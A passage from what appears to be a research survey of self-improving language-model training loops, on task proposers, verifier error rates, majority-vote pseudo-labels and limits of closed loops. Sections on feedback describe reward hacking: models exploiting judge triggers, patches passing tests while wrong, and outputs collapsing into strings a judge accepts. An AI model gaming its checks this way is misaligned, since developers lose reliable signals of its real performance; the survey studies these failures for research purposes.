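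In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 800 tasks, made 12,000 attempts at its own tasks, and trained on the successful ones. Its average success rate across four test environments rose from 12.0% to 23.5%. PAE, an earlier method in which a model also proposes tasks but without the executable tests, reached 12.9%. The gains varied widely by environment. Web browsing rose from 16.2% to 44.9%, which accounted for more than 60% of the total gain, while airline bookings rose from 2.5% to 4.2%.

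When a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, supplied the attempts instead, the new tasks gave 32.2% and PAE's gave 30.1%. So careful task checking made the biggest difference when the agent had to learn from its own attempts, where a broken test can reward the wrong behaviour. The proposer was the same fixed model throughout, so the experiment shows the effect of better tasks but not of training the proposer.

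*Agent0* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does train its proposer. It starts from R-Zero's design and gives the solver a code interpreter, which the solver can call several times while working on a problem. It also adds a term to the proposer's reward that grows with the number of tool calls in the solver's attempt, up to four. This term addresses a weakness in the 50% rule. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) points out that the uncertainty score measures how uncertain the solver is, not whether the problem calls for a tool. Counting calls is a crude fix because a call is counted even if it didn't help.

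Over three rounds, the tasks became harder and involved more use of the interpreter. The first-round solver passed 64% of the first round's tasks and 51% of the third's, and the average number of tool calls per task rose from 1.65 to 2.60. Qwen3-8B-Base's average mathematics score rose from 49.2 to 58.2, which the paper reports as an 18% improvement (in relative terms). Giving the untrained model the interpreter raised the score to 53.2, so training accounts for about five of the nine points.

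Xia and colleagues also ran the loop with an untrained proposer, and the model scored 46.8, lower than before any training. It also ended below its starting score when they removed the tool reward (48.7) or the duplicate penalty (47.9). Unsuitable tasks may well harm a solver, but the size of Agent0's drop may partly reflect its particular set-up, since R-Zero gained 3.5 points with an untrained proposer and the same base model.

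### How much does training the proposer add?

The cleanest test of this is *SynCo* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which works on mathematics problems rather than tool use. It updates the proposer and the solver together, from the same batch, so that neither has to wait for the other. Before writing a problem, the proposer reads a summary of recent tasks, the solver's weak points and the reasons for past rejections. It then writes the problem with a reference solution and an answer, and a verifier rejects anything incomplete, inconsistent or repeated. The solver receives only the problem. The proposer's reward multiplies scores for the task's quality, the reliability of its answer and its "teachability", which is highest when the solver succeeds on some attempts and fails on others.

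Qwen3-8B averaged 72.4 on eight benchmarks before training and 78.7 after. When the proposer was frozen but still read the updated summaries, the average was 75.9. More than half of the 2.9-point difference comes from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, two competition sets of 30 problems each, where the full system solved only two more problems per set than with the frozen proposer. The pooled result on four larger benchmarks is a better guide and shows a modest improvement, with the full system solving 56 more problems out of 3,438, including 45 that the original model had failed.

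The table makes the same comparison for several of the loops. Each row uses a different set of tests, so scores can only be compared within a row.

| Loop and starting model | Before training | Proposer not trained | Proposer trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 |
| Agent0, Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.2 (53.2 with the tool) | 46.8 | 58.2 |
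| SynCo, Qwen3-8B | 72.4 | 75.9 | 78.7 |

"Not trained" means slightly different things across these papers. In Absolute Zero, one model plays both roles, so the proposer still changed whenever the solver did and only lacked its own reward. With that caveat, training the proposer helped every time, but outside Agent0 the solver got between a third and four fifths of the total gain without it. Much of the improvement in these loops comes from practising on a large supply of reasonable tasks, and a proposer that targets its tasks well adds to that.

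### Changing what kinds of task exist

All of these proposers work within a space of tasks that somebody chose, such as competition mathematics or Python triplets. If the agent's weakness involves something the proposer cannot vary, more tasks of the usual kinds may miss it. For example, an airline agent may fail refund tasks because it struggles with arithmetic, or with making several database changes in the right order.

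*Know What You Don't Know* (Yang, Ping et al., 2026) describes EvoSyn, a system that keeps an explicit list of the task features it can control, such as the customer's intent, the policy that applies and the tools required. Each feature has a fixed set of values, and a budget sets how many tasks to make for each combination. After each round, the system checks where the solver fails. It shifts the budget if the existing features describe the weakness, and otherwise adds a feature to the list.

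In one run, the solver's failures after the first round clustered in tasks that needed many changes to the environment. EvoSyn added the number of changes as a feature and made more tasks that needed many of them. The remaining failures after the second round were in tasks that needed many lookups, so it added the number of lookups as a feature too. A control that didn't see the solver's failures proposed six plausible new features, but neither of these two.

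EvoSyn raised Qwen3-8B's average score across four customer-service and tool-use environments from 39.4% to 77.8%. The strongest rival method reached 64.5%, an R-Zero-style method reached 63.2%, and a version with a fixed list and budget reached 56.1%. However, most of the gain came in the first round, which took the model to 70.9% before any feedback had revised the tasks. The effect of feedback is clearer on CAR-Bench, where the versions with and without it started from the same first-round data and a score of 60.7%. Two more rounds of tasks without feedback left the score at 61.3%, while EvoSyn's revised tasks raised it to 72.6%. Without the component that adds features, the score was 63.3%.

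These numbers aren't directly comparable with R-Zero's or Absolute Zero's. Claude Opus 4.5, a far stronger model than the learner, wrote the tasks for the best result, and the learner trained by imitating a teacher's successful attempts. Training on a teacher's attempts fails Jiang's freshness criterion because the experience doesn't come from the current agent. When Qwen3-30B wrote the tasks, the final score was 61.2%. EvoSyn is good evidence that the choice of task dimensions matters, but even the smallest model that wrote its tasks was nearly four times the size of the learner.

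### What an attempt costs

To control the difficulty of its tasks, an agent has to estimate how often it succeeds at each one, which takes repeated attempts. R-Zero makes 80,000 attempts per round, ten for each of its 8,000 questions, just to filter them. Fewer attempts would make the estimates less precise. For a task with a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 16 percentage points with ten attempts and 25 with four.

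In mathematics this is practical, though it takes time. One SynCo training step took about 343 seconds, of which 45 were spent updating the solver's and proposer's weights and nearly all the rest producing and attempting tasks. Yang and colleagues report that an average batch contained 4.64 tasks with mixed outcomes, or 14.5% of the batch. Only those tasks gave the solver anything to learn from, so each one took roughly 74 seconds of running time. A step took 342 seconds with the proposer frozen, so training it added almost no time.

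Jiang ranks fields by this constraint. Reasoning tasks allow many attempts per round and reliable scoring, while navigating websites and apps allows few attempts because each one is a sequence of actions in a live environment. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, tool-using agents made 12,000 attempts of up to 15 steps each, less than a sixth of the number R-Zero makes in one round of filtering. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains agents to search, describes earlier self-evolving methods as computationally intensive for tasks that take several turns.

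Physical robots rank lowest on both counts. A robot has to carry out each motion in real time, and then the objects have to be put back. If an attempt took one minute, R-Zero's 80,000 attempts would keep one robot busy for 55 days. At the same pace, a hundred browsers running in parallel could finish in about 13 hours, but matching that would require a hundred robots. R-Zero's voting method doesn't work for robots either, because two motion sequences have no final answer to compare. Simulators ease both problems, as do learned models of the world, which let a robot practise on attempts generated by the model.

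How a loop checks its tasks should therefore depend partly on how much compute each attempt takes. A loop that needs little compute per attempt can write thousands of questions and use the solver's results to sort them. When each attempt takes a lot of compute, it makes more sense to reject bad tasks beforehand, as the Self-Challenging Agent does by running a few short programs.

### Trivial, repetitive and unsolvable tasks

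Proposers drift towards easy tasks even when their reward discourages it. In SynCo, the share of tasks that the solver always got right rose from 34% at the start of training to 60% at the end, while the share with mixed outcomes fell from 31% to under 10%. The tasks stayed well formed and became more novel, but novelty had almost no correlation with whether a task produced mixed outcomes.

Part of the reason is that the proposer can't tell in advance which tasks will be useful. SynCo's proposer labelled each task by expected difficulty, and the solver did fail completely on more of the tasks labelled "hard". But the useful tasks are those with mixed outcomes, and these made up 16.8% of the tasks labelled "learnable" and 16.0% of the hard ones. Making a task harder mostly moved it from always right to always wrong. An instruction like R-Zero's, to write problems that fewer than 30% of strong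 students can solve, is unlikely to do better.

The 50% reward can cause repetition. Once a proposer finds a question that splits the solver's answers, the easiest way to earn the reward again is to reuse the question with different numbers. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns that the uncertainty reward alone can collapse a batch into near-duplicates, and its 15-round run of R-Zero peaked in the fourth round. R-Zero's penalty only partly prevents repetition. It measures similarity with BLEU, a score of how many short word sequences two texts share, so a problem about trains and the same problem about boats can pass as different. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) therefore describes the diversity the penalty encourages as surface-level. The penalty also compares questions only within one batch, so the proposer can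 use the same idea in every batch.

Unsolvable tasks are the hardest to catch without an outside check because they can look ideally difficult. If a question has two defensible readings, the solver's answers may split five to five, which earns the proposer R-Zero's maximum reward of 1. R-Zero's filter also keeps the question, because five out of ten is in the middle of its accepted range. Absolute Zero prevents this in its deduction tasks by running the program to get the answer, and the Self-Challenging Agent does so by requiring a working solution. But a task can have a guaranteed answer and still be too hard to solve. For example, a program that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function makes a valid abduction task, but the solver has almost no chance of recovering an input that works. Absolute Zero gives the proposer no reward for such a task, but only after the solver has tried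 it and failed.

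## How accurate must the feedback be?

A well-chosen task doesn't help if the verifier rewards the wrong attempts at it, but the evidence doesn't support a minimum accuracy for verifiers. In one experiment, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. In another, judges that were right 81% of the time or less left a model worse than it started. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports both results and concludes that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate.

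### Where feedback comes from

The available feedback depends on the domain, and each source tends to make its own kind of mistake.

| Source of feedback | Where it is available | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Running code or a proof checker | Programming, formal mathematics, simulators, apps whose state a script can read | Accepts wrong work that the tests or the formal statement don't rule out |
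| Comparison with a known or computed answer | Mathematics and other questions with a short final answer | Rejects right answers written in an unexpected form |
| Majority vote among the model's own answers | The same questions, even when nobody knows the answer | Rewards a popular mistake |
| The model as its own judge | Anything the model can read, including essays and advice | Accepts too much |
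| A judge trained inside the loop | The same | Learns from mislabelled comparisons |

Unit tests only catch the errors someone thought to test for. An attacker allowed several tries found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong on 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Proof checkers such as Lean have a narrower weakness, which is that the formal statement they check a proof against may not capture the original problem. When one system automatically translated answers into formal statements before proving them, 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right.

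Programs that compare final answers tend instead to reject right answers. In mathematics, nearly everything they accept is right, but they reject 7% to 14% of right answers. On general-science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of right answers. Language-model judges are usually more lenient. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

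Moving an agent out of a test environment can also remove its best verifier. Jiang notes that a script can read the state of a sandboxed website, while a model judging from a screenshot may miss what happened in the database. A simulator can report whether a robot completed its task, but on real hardware the evidence is often only visual. Open-ended image generation has no comparable script, and models readily game the rewards they give themselves.

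### How much does a verifier improve the answers?

A loop that keeps only the answers its verifier accepts gains something if those answers are better than average. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the difference the generation-verification gap:

$$\text{gap} = S_{\text{weighted}} - S_{\text{all}}$$

Here $S_{\text{all}}$ is the average true score of the model's answers, and $S_{\text{weighted}}$ is the same average after the answers are filtered or reweighted using the verifier's judgements. If the model verifies its own answers, a positive gap means that it can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones better than its answers suggest.

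Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 40 of them right. Its verifier accepts 80% of the right answers (32) and 30% of the wrong ones (18). Of the 50 accepted answers, 64% are right, compared with 40% of all the answers, so the gap is 24 percentage points. The language-model verifier has similar error rates on MATH-500, so a verifier that accepts almost a third of wrong answers can still be quite useful.

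Fine-tuning on the accepted answers should then raise the model's accuracy by about the size of the gap, minus whatever training fails to reproduce. But two of the models in Song and colleagues' experiments gained more than the gap in their first round because they had learned to put the answer in the required format. The gap is therefore a cleaner measure of self-improvement than the change in a benchmark score.

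Song and colleagues also use a relative version, which divides the gap by the room left for improvement. In the example, that is 24 out of 60 points, or 40%. A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point, and its remaining mistakes are probably hard to spot. With suitable verification prompts, the relative gap grew steadily as pretraining compute increased. With nearly every method, the smallest models, such as Qwen-2 with half a billion weights, had no positive gap, although they got a reasonable number of answers right.

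The usual argument for self-improvement is that checking an answer is easier than producing it, but this helps only if the model can do the checking. Song and colleagues measured how much a model's accuracy rises when it filters its own answers. They tried 4×4 Sudoku, where checking a finished grid takes a few simple comparisons. Filtering gave essentially no gain for Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion weights, but it gained 17 points for the 72-billion version, which solved 8.82% of the puzzles without it. On trivia questions, the 72-billion model was right 41% of the time and filtering added less than one point, apparently because recognising the right answer took the same knowledge as giving it.

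*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes factual gaps from computational ones, as in Sudoku, and aesthetic ones, where a model can prefer better writing than it can produce. In its experiments, eight models trained on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, consistently learned to verify a fact before they could state it. This is compatible with the trivia result, because a factual gap can exist without being much use to a loop. While the gap exists, a model may almost never produce the right answer by itself, so filtering its answers would leave little to train on. Once the model can produce the answer reliably, the gap closes.

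Davidson and colleagues also found that when training replaced an old fact with a new one, the models stated the new answer but still accepted both as correct. An agent that has to keep its knowledge current would therefore accept outdated answers if it used such a model to check its own answers.

The gap also depends on which model writes the answers. With the same verifier, the gap shrank as the generator became more capable, because the remaining errors were harder to detect. Combining two ways of asking a model to verify its work often helped, since the two methods made partly different mistakes. For Qwen-2 with 1.5 billion weights, one method gave a gap of 5.3 points and another gave 2.8. Accepting only answers that passed both gave a gap of 7.7.

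### Right answers must earn rewards more often

In reinforcement learning, an imperfect verifier points the update in the right direction if it rewards right answers more often than wrong ones. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are right, $t$ the rate at which right answers get a reward, and $f$ the rate at which wrong answers get one. The average reward is

$$q = pt + (1-p)f$$

Training compares each answer with this average. The expected advantages are

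$$t - q = (1-p)(t-f) \quad\text{for a right answer,}$$

$$f - q = -p(t-f) \quad\text{for a wrong one.}$$

If $t$ exceeds $f$, training makes right answers more probable and wrong ones less probable. If the rates are equal, the expected update is zero. If $f$ is larger, training makes the model worse. In the example, $t$ is 0.8 and $f$ is 0.3, so the expected advantage is +0.3 for a right answer and −0.2 for a wrong one.

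Filtering depends on the same difference. The generation-verification gap in this setting is $p(1-p)(t-f)/q$, which again gives 24 points.

A verifier's overall accuracy can hide this difference. If only 5% of a model's answers are right, a verifier that rejects everything is 95% accurate, but $t$ and $f$ are both zero and the model learns nothing. A verifier can still help when most of the answers it accepts are wrong. If 10% of all answers are right but 30% of the accepted ones are, $t$ is larger than $f$.

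*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models continued training with group-relative scoring under this kind of noise. In this model, the average advantage of right answers over wrong ones is $(t-f)/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is 1.0 in the example, compared with 2.04 for a perfect verifier. As long as $t$ exceeds $f$, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero, so noise slows learning without changing the final result. If $t$ is less than $f$, the share of wrong answers rises towards one.

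This result depends on several conditions:

- The verifier's error rates depend only on whether an answer is right, and not on what it says.
- The model already produces a right answer some of the time, because training cannot reinforce an answer that never appears.
- Each update is small, and there are enough attempts for the average behaviour to dominate.
- Training can continue for as long as necessary without a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the penalty, training settles at a point where some wrong answers remain.

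Verifier errors may also slow training more than Rad and colleagues estimate. They calculate that training takes roughly twice as many steps with a verifier with $t-f = 0.5$ as with a perfect one. But their equations imply that, late in training, the remaining error after $n$ steps falls as $1/n^2$ with a perfect verifier and only as $1/n$ with one that sometimes rejects right answers. Reducing the error a hundredfold then takes about a hundred times as many steps, compared with about ten times as many with a perfect verifier.

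To test the threshold, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on Python tasks and corrupted the rewards at chosen rates. Accuracy rose when $t$ exceeded $f$ and fell when it did not. Noise still lowered the score the model reached within the fixed length of the experiment. With $t-f = 0.3$, the model scored about 15 or 16, depending on the mix of errors, compared with 20.8 on clean rewards.

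*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports results for a larger grid of error rates on coding tasks. The best average test reward during training was 0.892 when both rates were 5%, 0.869 at 30%, 0.851 at 40% and 0.781 at 50%, where $t$ and $f$ are equal. Most settings had only one run, so small differences between them mean little, but performance generally declines slowly until the verifier is close to guessing, which fits the theory.

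Rad and colleagues got a slightly worse result when most of the verifier's errors were wrong answers accepted (14.6) than when most were right answers rejected (16.0). Gupta and Joshi take this as evidence that false acceptances do more harm. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* is more cautious, since swapping the two error rates also changes the verifier's overall accuracy unless exactly half the answers are right. Which type of error is worse seems to be an open question when errors are random, but false acceptances are clearly more dangerous when an agent can exploit the errors.

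Two results don't fit the simple condition. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of its questions had flipped rewards, although $t-f$ was still 0.4. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, where $t$ equals $f$, compared with 29.1 points from true rewards. Researchers disagree about why random rewards helped. One explanation is that a detail of the training algorithm amplifies the model's existing tendency to reason in code. Another is that its training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them. Other model families gained little or got worse with random rewards, so the result is poor evidence that feedback doesn't matter.

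### When wrong answers agree

Majority voting violates the first of Rad and colleagues' conditions, because a wrong answer's chance of a reward depends on how many other attempts make the same mistake. *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning, 2025) takes its pseudo-labels from a vote, as R-Zero does, but trains directly on a benchmark's questions. The model answers each question 64 times for the vote and trains on 32 of those attempts. This training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%.

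Suppose 40% of the model's answers to a question are right, and the rest are all different. The vote picks the right answer, so all of the right attempts and none of the wrong ones get a reward. Now suppose 40% are right but 50% share one error, such as counting positions from one. With enough votes, the vote picks that wrong answer every time. No right answer gets a reward, but five out of six wrong answers do, so $t$ is 0 and $f$ is 0.83. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but training improves it in the first and makes it worse in the second.

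Collecting more votes makes the second case worse. With 64 votes, the right answer would win about one time in five by luck, and with thousands it would almost never win. Each update also makes the shared error more common, so the next vote is more lopsided. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that voting discards information that might have served as a warning, since every minority answer gets a reward of zero however close the vote was.

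Defenders of voting point out that the rewards are much more accurate than the labels. If the label is wrong and an attempt is wrong in some other way, the attempt still correctly gets zero. At the start of TTRL's training, only 37% of majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were. *TR-ICRL* (2026), which feeds such rewards back to the model as text, calls this effect a "lucky reward" and measured an accuracy of 16.56% for labels and 71.71% for rewards on AIME 2024.

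However, an update can be wrong even when most of the rewards are accurate. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 10 are right, 15 share a mistake and 75 are all different. The shared mistake wins the vote, so those 15 answers are rewarded and the 10 right ones get zero. The 75 scattered answers correctly get zero, which makes 75% of the rewards accurate. Whenever the most common answer is wrong, $t$ is zero and $f$ is not, so the expected update on that question points the wrong way.

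The gains probably come from questions where the majority answer was right from the start, plus some transfer between questions. If 37% of the starting majorities were right, a model that converged on them would score 37%, close to the 40.2% that TTRL reached. The comparison is rough because the two figures may come from different runs.

An average score can hide the fact that a model has stopped solving some problems. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, three models trained on self-generated rewards lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly found that a model learned to solve some competition problems consistently but got worse at others that its first vote had answered correctly. The paper attributes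 the losses to repeated reinforcement of wrong majorities on other problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes safeguards against losing right answers altogether, which raised the average modestly in one comparison, from 57.6% to 59.7%.

Shared errors also undermine a common way of judging feedback by its accuracy. Group-relative training depends on whether the verifier scores right attempts above wrong ones. Jiang converts one measure into the other. Take a right attempt and a wrong one, and let $a$ be the chance that the verifier's verdict on an attempt is correct. The verifier orders the pair correctly if both verdicts are correct, with probability $a^2$, and reverses it if both are wrong, with probability $(1-a)^2$. If only one verdict is wrong, the pair is tied and drops out. Among the remaining pairs,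 the share in the right order is

$$\frac{a^2}{a^2 + (1-a)^2}$$

By this formula, a verifier that is right 75% of the time orders 90% of the untied pairs correctly, provided that its errors on different attempts are independent and it is equally accurate on right and wrong attempts. In the example with 15 shared mistakes, 75% of the verdicts are also correct, but every untied pair is in the wrong order.

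It is also doubtful that other verifiers make independent errors. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between an answer checker's failures on eight attempts at the same question, although the question's difficulty may explain part of it. They also cite a finding that nine leading language-model judges together provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Adding more judges of the same type may therefore improve feedback much less than adding independent ones would.

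A modest amount of outside information can correct a false consensus. One method weighted votes using a tool-based verifier and beat plain voting on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, even though only 25% to 39% of the answers the verifier accepted were correct. Using the same verifier to reject answers outright made results worse. In another study, obtaining true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

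### Errors that an agent can learn to trigger

A verifier can pass every check on the starting model's answers and still fail later, because training changes those answers. Suppose a judge approves anything containing a certain word, and the word appears in one wrong answer out of a hundred. At first $f$ is slightly above zero. But answers with that word always get a reward, so training makes them more common. As they spread, $f$ rises until the reward no longer depends on whether the answer is right.

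Researchers have deliberately produced this effect in arithmetic tasks. When a checker accepted any answer containing the trigger word "python", accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When it instead accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because it offered too small an advantage over solving the problem.

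Language-model judges have many such weaknesses even when no one plants them. Meaningless symbols or stock solution openings fooled Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 14.6%. In one training run against a susceptible judge, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

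A judge that is 81% accurate can do more harm than flipping 40% of the rewards at random. Random flips have no pattern for a model to learn, so their effects largely cancel over many questions. A judge's mistakes tend to follow a pattern, and reinforcement learning finds patterns that raise the score. To be useful, a test of a verifier must therefore use the agent's own answers and be repeated as those answers change.

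### Feedback without answers to check

Essays and travel plans have no final answer to compare or vote on, so J-Zero, the loop that trains a proposer, a solver and a judge in turn, relies on the judge for all its scores. The solver is rewarded for high scores, the proposer is rewarded more for tasks on which the solver scores low, and the loop trains on the tasks where the solver's scores vary most. The judge must learn from something other than its own judgments, or it would reinforce its own biases.

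Chu and colleagues avoid this problem by training the judge on pairs of answers in which they expect one to be better because of how it was produced. In half the pairs, the solver's answer should be better than the proposer's, since only the solver is trained to answer tasks. In the other half, the solver answers a few smaller parts of the task and the proposer combines them, which should give a better answer than the solver gives when it does the whole task at once.

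J-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on tasks with checkable answers or instructions from 44.9 to 54.4, while R-Zero reached 49.6. On open-ended writing and advice, J-Zero raised the average from 9.6 to 20.8, while R-Zero reached 12.7. J-Zero with a frozen judge reached 52.7 on the checkable tasks and 16.4 on the open-ended ones, so retraining the judge accounted for about a fifth of the gain on the former and two fifths on the latter.

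The labels on the judge's training pairs were often wrong. When Claude Opus 4.8 compared the answers independently, it agreed with 87.9% of the solver-over-proposer labels in the first round, but with only 21.1% of the labels that favoured the combined answer. The two kinds of pair were mixed equally, so overall agreement was about 55%, close to chance. Opus preferred the combined answers less than half the time until the fourth round, when the solver had become good enough at the parts. Meanwhile, its agreement with the solver-over-proposer labels fell, eventually to about 66%.

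J-Zero may have worked despite this because its judge was already good. The judge scored 92.6% on RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models, before the loop began and 94.0% at the end. Most of the improvement was on hard pairs, where the better answer has the plainer style, which suggests the judge did not simply learn to prefer polished writing. The open-ended benchmarks are weaker evidence, because other language models graded the answers and may share some of the judge's preferences. The gains were also much smaller with a 3-billion-weight Llama model, whose overall average rose from 30.6 to 31.7.

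Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, do without a judge. Their proposer writes a request $q$ and a short hint $h$, and the solver answers once with the hint and once without. The loop then measures how much less probable the hint makes the unaided answer, token by token:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[\log \pi(a_i \mid q, a_{<i}) - \log \pi(a_i \mid q, h, a_{<i})\right]$$

Here $\pi$ gives the solver's probabilities, and $a_1$ to $a_T$ are the tokens of the unaided answer. If the hint halves the probability of every token, $\delta$ is about 0.69. The proposer's reward increases with $\delta$, with penalties for long hints and repeated requests. The solver is then trained to prefer its hinted answer to its unaided one, so that it will later write the better version without a hint.

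$\delta$ measures how much a hint changes the solver's answer, but a misleading hint can change it as much as a helpful one. A hint can also give the answer away. Partly for that reason, the loop discards the half of the pairs with the highest $\delta$, even though the proposer was trained to produce such pairs. In the remaining pairs, $\delta$ averaged around 0.05, so the hint made the old answer's tokens only about 5% less probable.

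After two rounds, the average over seven measures rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The score for open-ended conversation, which G-Zero was designed for, rose from 24.12 to 27.86 on Llama but fell from 8.94 to 8.47 on Qwen. Huang, Liu and colleagues also prove that an idealised version of G-Zero gets close to the best possible solver, but the bound includes a term for pairs in which the hinted answer is not the better one. The proof therefore relies on the assumption that hints usually help, and the researchers report no direct check of how often they do.

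In Chu and colleagues' own comparison on Qwen3-4B-Base, G-Zero raised the open-ended average by 1.3 points and J-Zero raised it by 11.2. But G-Zero is strictly closed, while J-Zero's judge had already been trained on preference data from outside the loop. J-Zero still gained 6.8 points with its judge frozen, so much of its lead probably comes from that earlier training.

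## Can a closed loop teach a model anything new?

G-Zero is strictly closed, and its gains were small. Arguably, they had to be, because a model that trains only on its own output receives no new information about the world. For example, it can't learn the result of an experiment if that result wasn't in its earlier training data.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give two formal versions of this argument. One is about imitation. Suppose a successor model $R$ trains to predict text that the current model $Q$ wrote. Its average loss over all possible texts $x$ is

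$$\text{loss}(R) = H(Q) + \sum_x Q(x)\,\log\frac{Q(x)}{R(x)}$$

Here $H(Q)$ is the randomness in the current model's output, which the successor can't affect. The sum measures how much the two models differ and is zero when they are identical, so the best possible successor is an exact copy. With a limited sample, the successor will differ slightly from the current model, but nothing makes that difference an improvement.

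The other version is the data-processing inequality. Let $M$ be some fact about the world, $D$ the data a model learned from, $B$ its background information, and $Y$ anything it produces from them. Then

$$I(M;Y) \le I(M;D,B)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. However much the model reasons or rewrites, its output can't reveal more about $M$ than its inputs did.

The imitation argument applies only to loops that train a model to imitate every answer it generates. A loop that filters or scores the answers trains toward a different target, so the next model need not be a copy of the last. The data-processing inequality is harder to avoid because it applies to every strictly closed loop, regardless of the training method.

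### Computation can stand in for data

The rules of chess fit on a page, and in principle they determine the best move in every position. A program that learns by playing itself gets no information beyond those rules, yet it can become very strong. In the sense of the inequality, it has learned nothing, because someone with unlimited computing power could have worked out every move from the rules. A player with limited computing power can't do that, so what the program learns from self-play makes an enormous difference to how well it plays.

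Factoring is a smaller example. The number 8,633 fully determines its prime factors, 89 and 97. Multiplying the two primes takes one step, but recovering them takes a search. A proposer can therefore easily set a problem that is hard for the solver, even if both are the same model.

In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) respond to the objection that a closed loop can't teach a model anything new. They argue that some of the structure in a model's data takes too much computation for the model to use, so it looks like noise. Training can turn part of that apparent noise into patterns the model can use.

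Liu and colleagues support this with a theorem about one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. For a learner with limited computing power, predicting the input from the output is measurably harder than predicting the output from the input. The theorem doesn't show that a solver can learn the harder direction. No efficient solver can reverse a one-way function, so it would learn nothing from a task built on one. Liu and colleagues accept that the difference in difficulty has to suit the solver.

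The reply also applies only to what a model can derive from what it already has. A closed loop could improve a model's arithmetic, logic or chess, but it couldn't supply a fact that is neither in the model's training data nor derivable from it.

### How much structure can a learner absorb?

To make the reply measurable, Liu and colleagues use a quantity called epiplexity, which Finzi and colleagues introduced in 2026. It starts from the idea of describing a data set in two parts: a predictor, and a list of corrections wherever the predictor is surprised. A longer predictor is worthwhile only if it saves more on corrections than it adds in length. The best choice is

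$$P^\star = \arg\min_{P}\,\bigl(|P| + L_P(X)\bigr)$$

where $|P|$ is the length of the predictor in bits and $L_P(X)$, the average of $-\log_2 P(X)$, is the expected length of the corrections for data $X$. Only predictors with at most $C$ parameters and computing time $T$ are allowed. The learnable information in the data is $|P^\star|$, the length of the best predictor. The corrections that remain are what looks random to this learner.

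A million zeros contain almost no learnable information, because a tiny predictor gets them all right. A million coin flips also contain almost none, because no predictor can do better than chance. Records of good chess games contain a lot, but only for a learner large enough to learn the tactics.

In practice, the researchers train a model on the data and compare its loss on each token before and after. A token whose loss falls from five bits to two contributes three bits of learnable information. The result of a fair coin flip has a loss of one bit both times, so it contributes nothing.

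Liu and colleagues argue that a loop must meet three requirements to keep improving:

- The roles must keep pace with each other. Setting and checking tasks is often easier than solving them, so a weaker proposer and verifier can train a stronger solver. The solver's gains then have to reach the other roles, for example by turning its best solutions into new tasks.
- Capacity must grow. A model of fixed size can hold only so much structure, and with a fixed limit on the length of its answers it will fail long problems because it runs out of room.
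- The loop must actively look for outside information. The proposer should find out where the solver fails, look for documents on the subject, and write tasks that depend on them.

In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues measured learnable information in the three Absolute Zero task types. Three proposer models wrote the tasks, and Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion weights learned from them. Stronger proposers wrote tasks with more learnable information, and induction tasks, where the solver must write the program, contained far more of it than the other two types. As learner size increased, the measured amount first rose and then fell, which they attribute to larger models memorising the data. This complicates the capacity requirement. In their formula, a larger learner never needs a longer total description, but the part that counts as learnable can shrink.

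The second experiment ran Absolute Zero's training on a model with 3 billion weights for nine rounds. The solver's reward rose on all three task types, from 0.15 to 0.94 on abduction. Learnable information showed no such trend. In the induction tasks, the nine values were 76, 77, 459, 460, 77, 77, 462, 77 and 474 thousand bits. The paper presents this as instability that the rewards don't show. But the values jump between two levels, and the tasks themselves are unlikely to have changed sixfold and back. The estimate depends on which pass through the data gives the shortest total description, so a small change in the tasks may have moved it from one pass to another.

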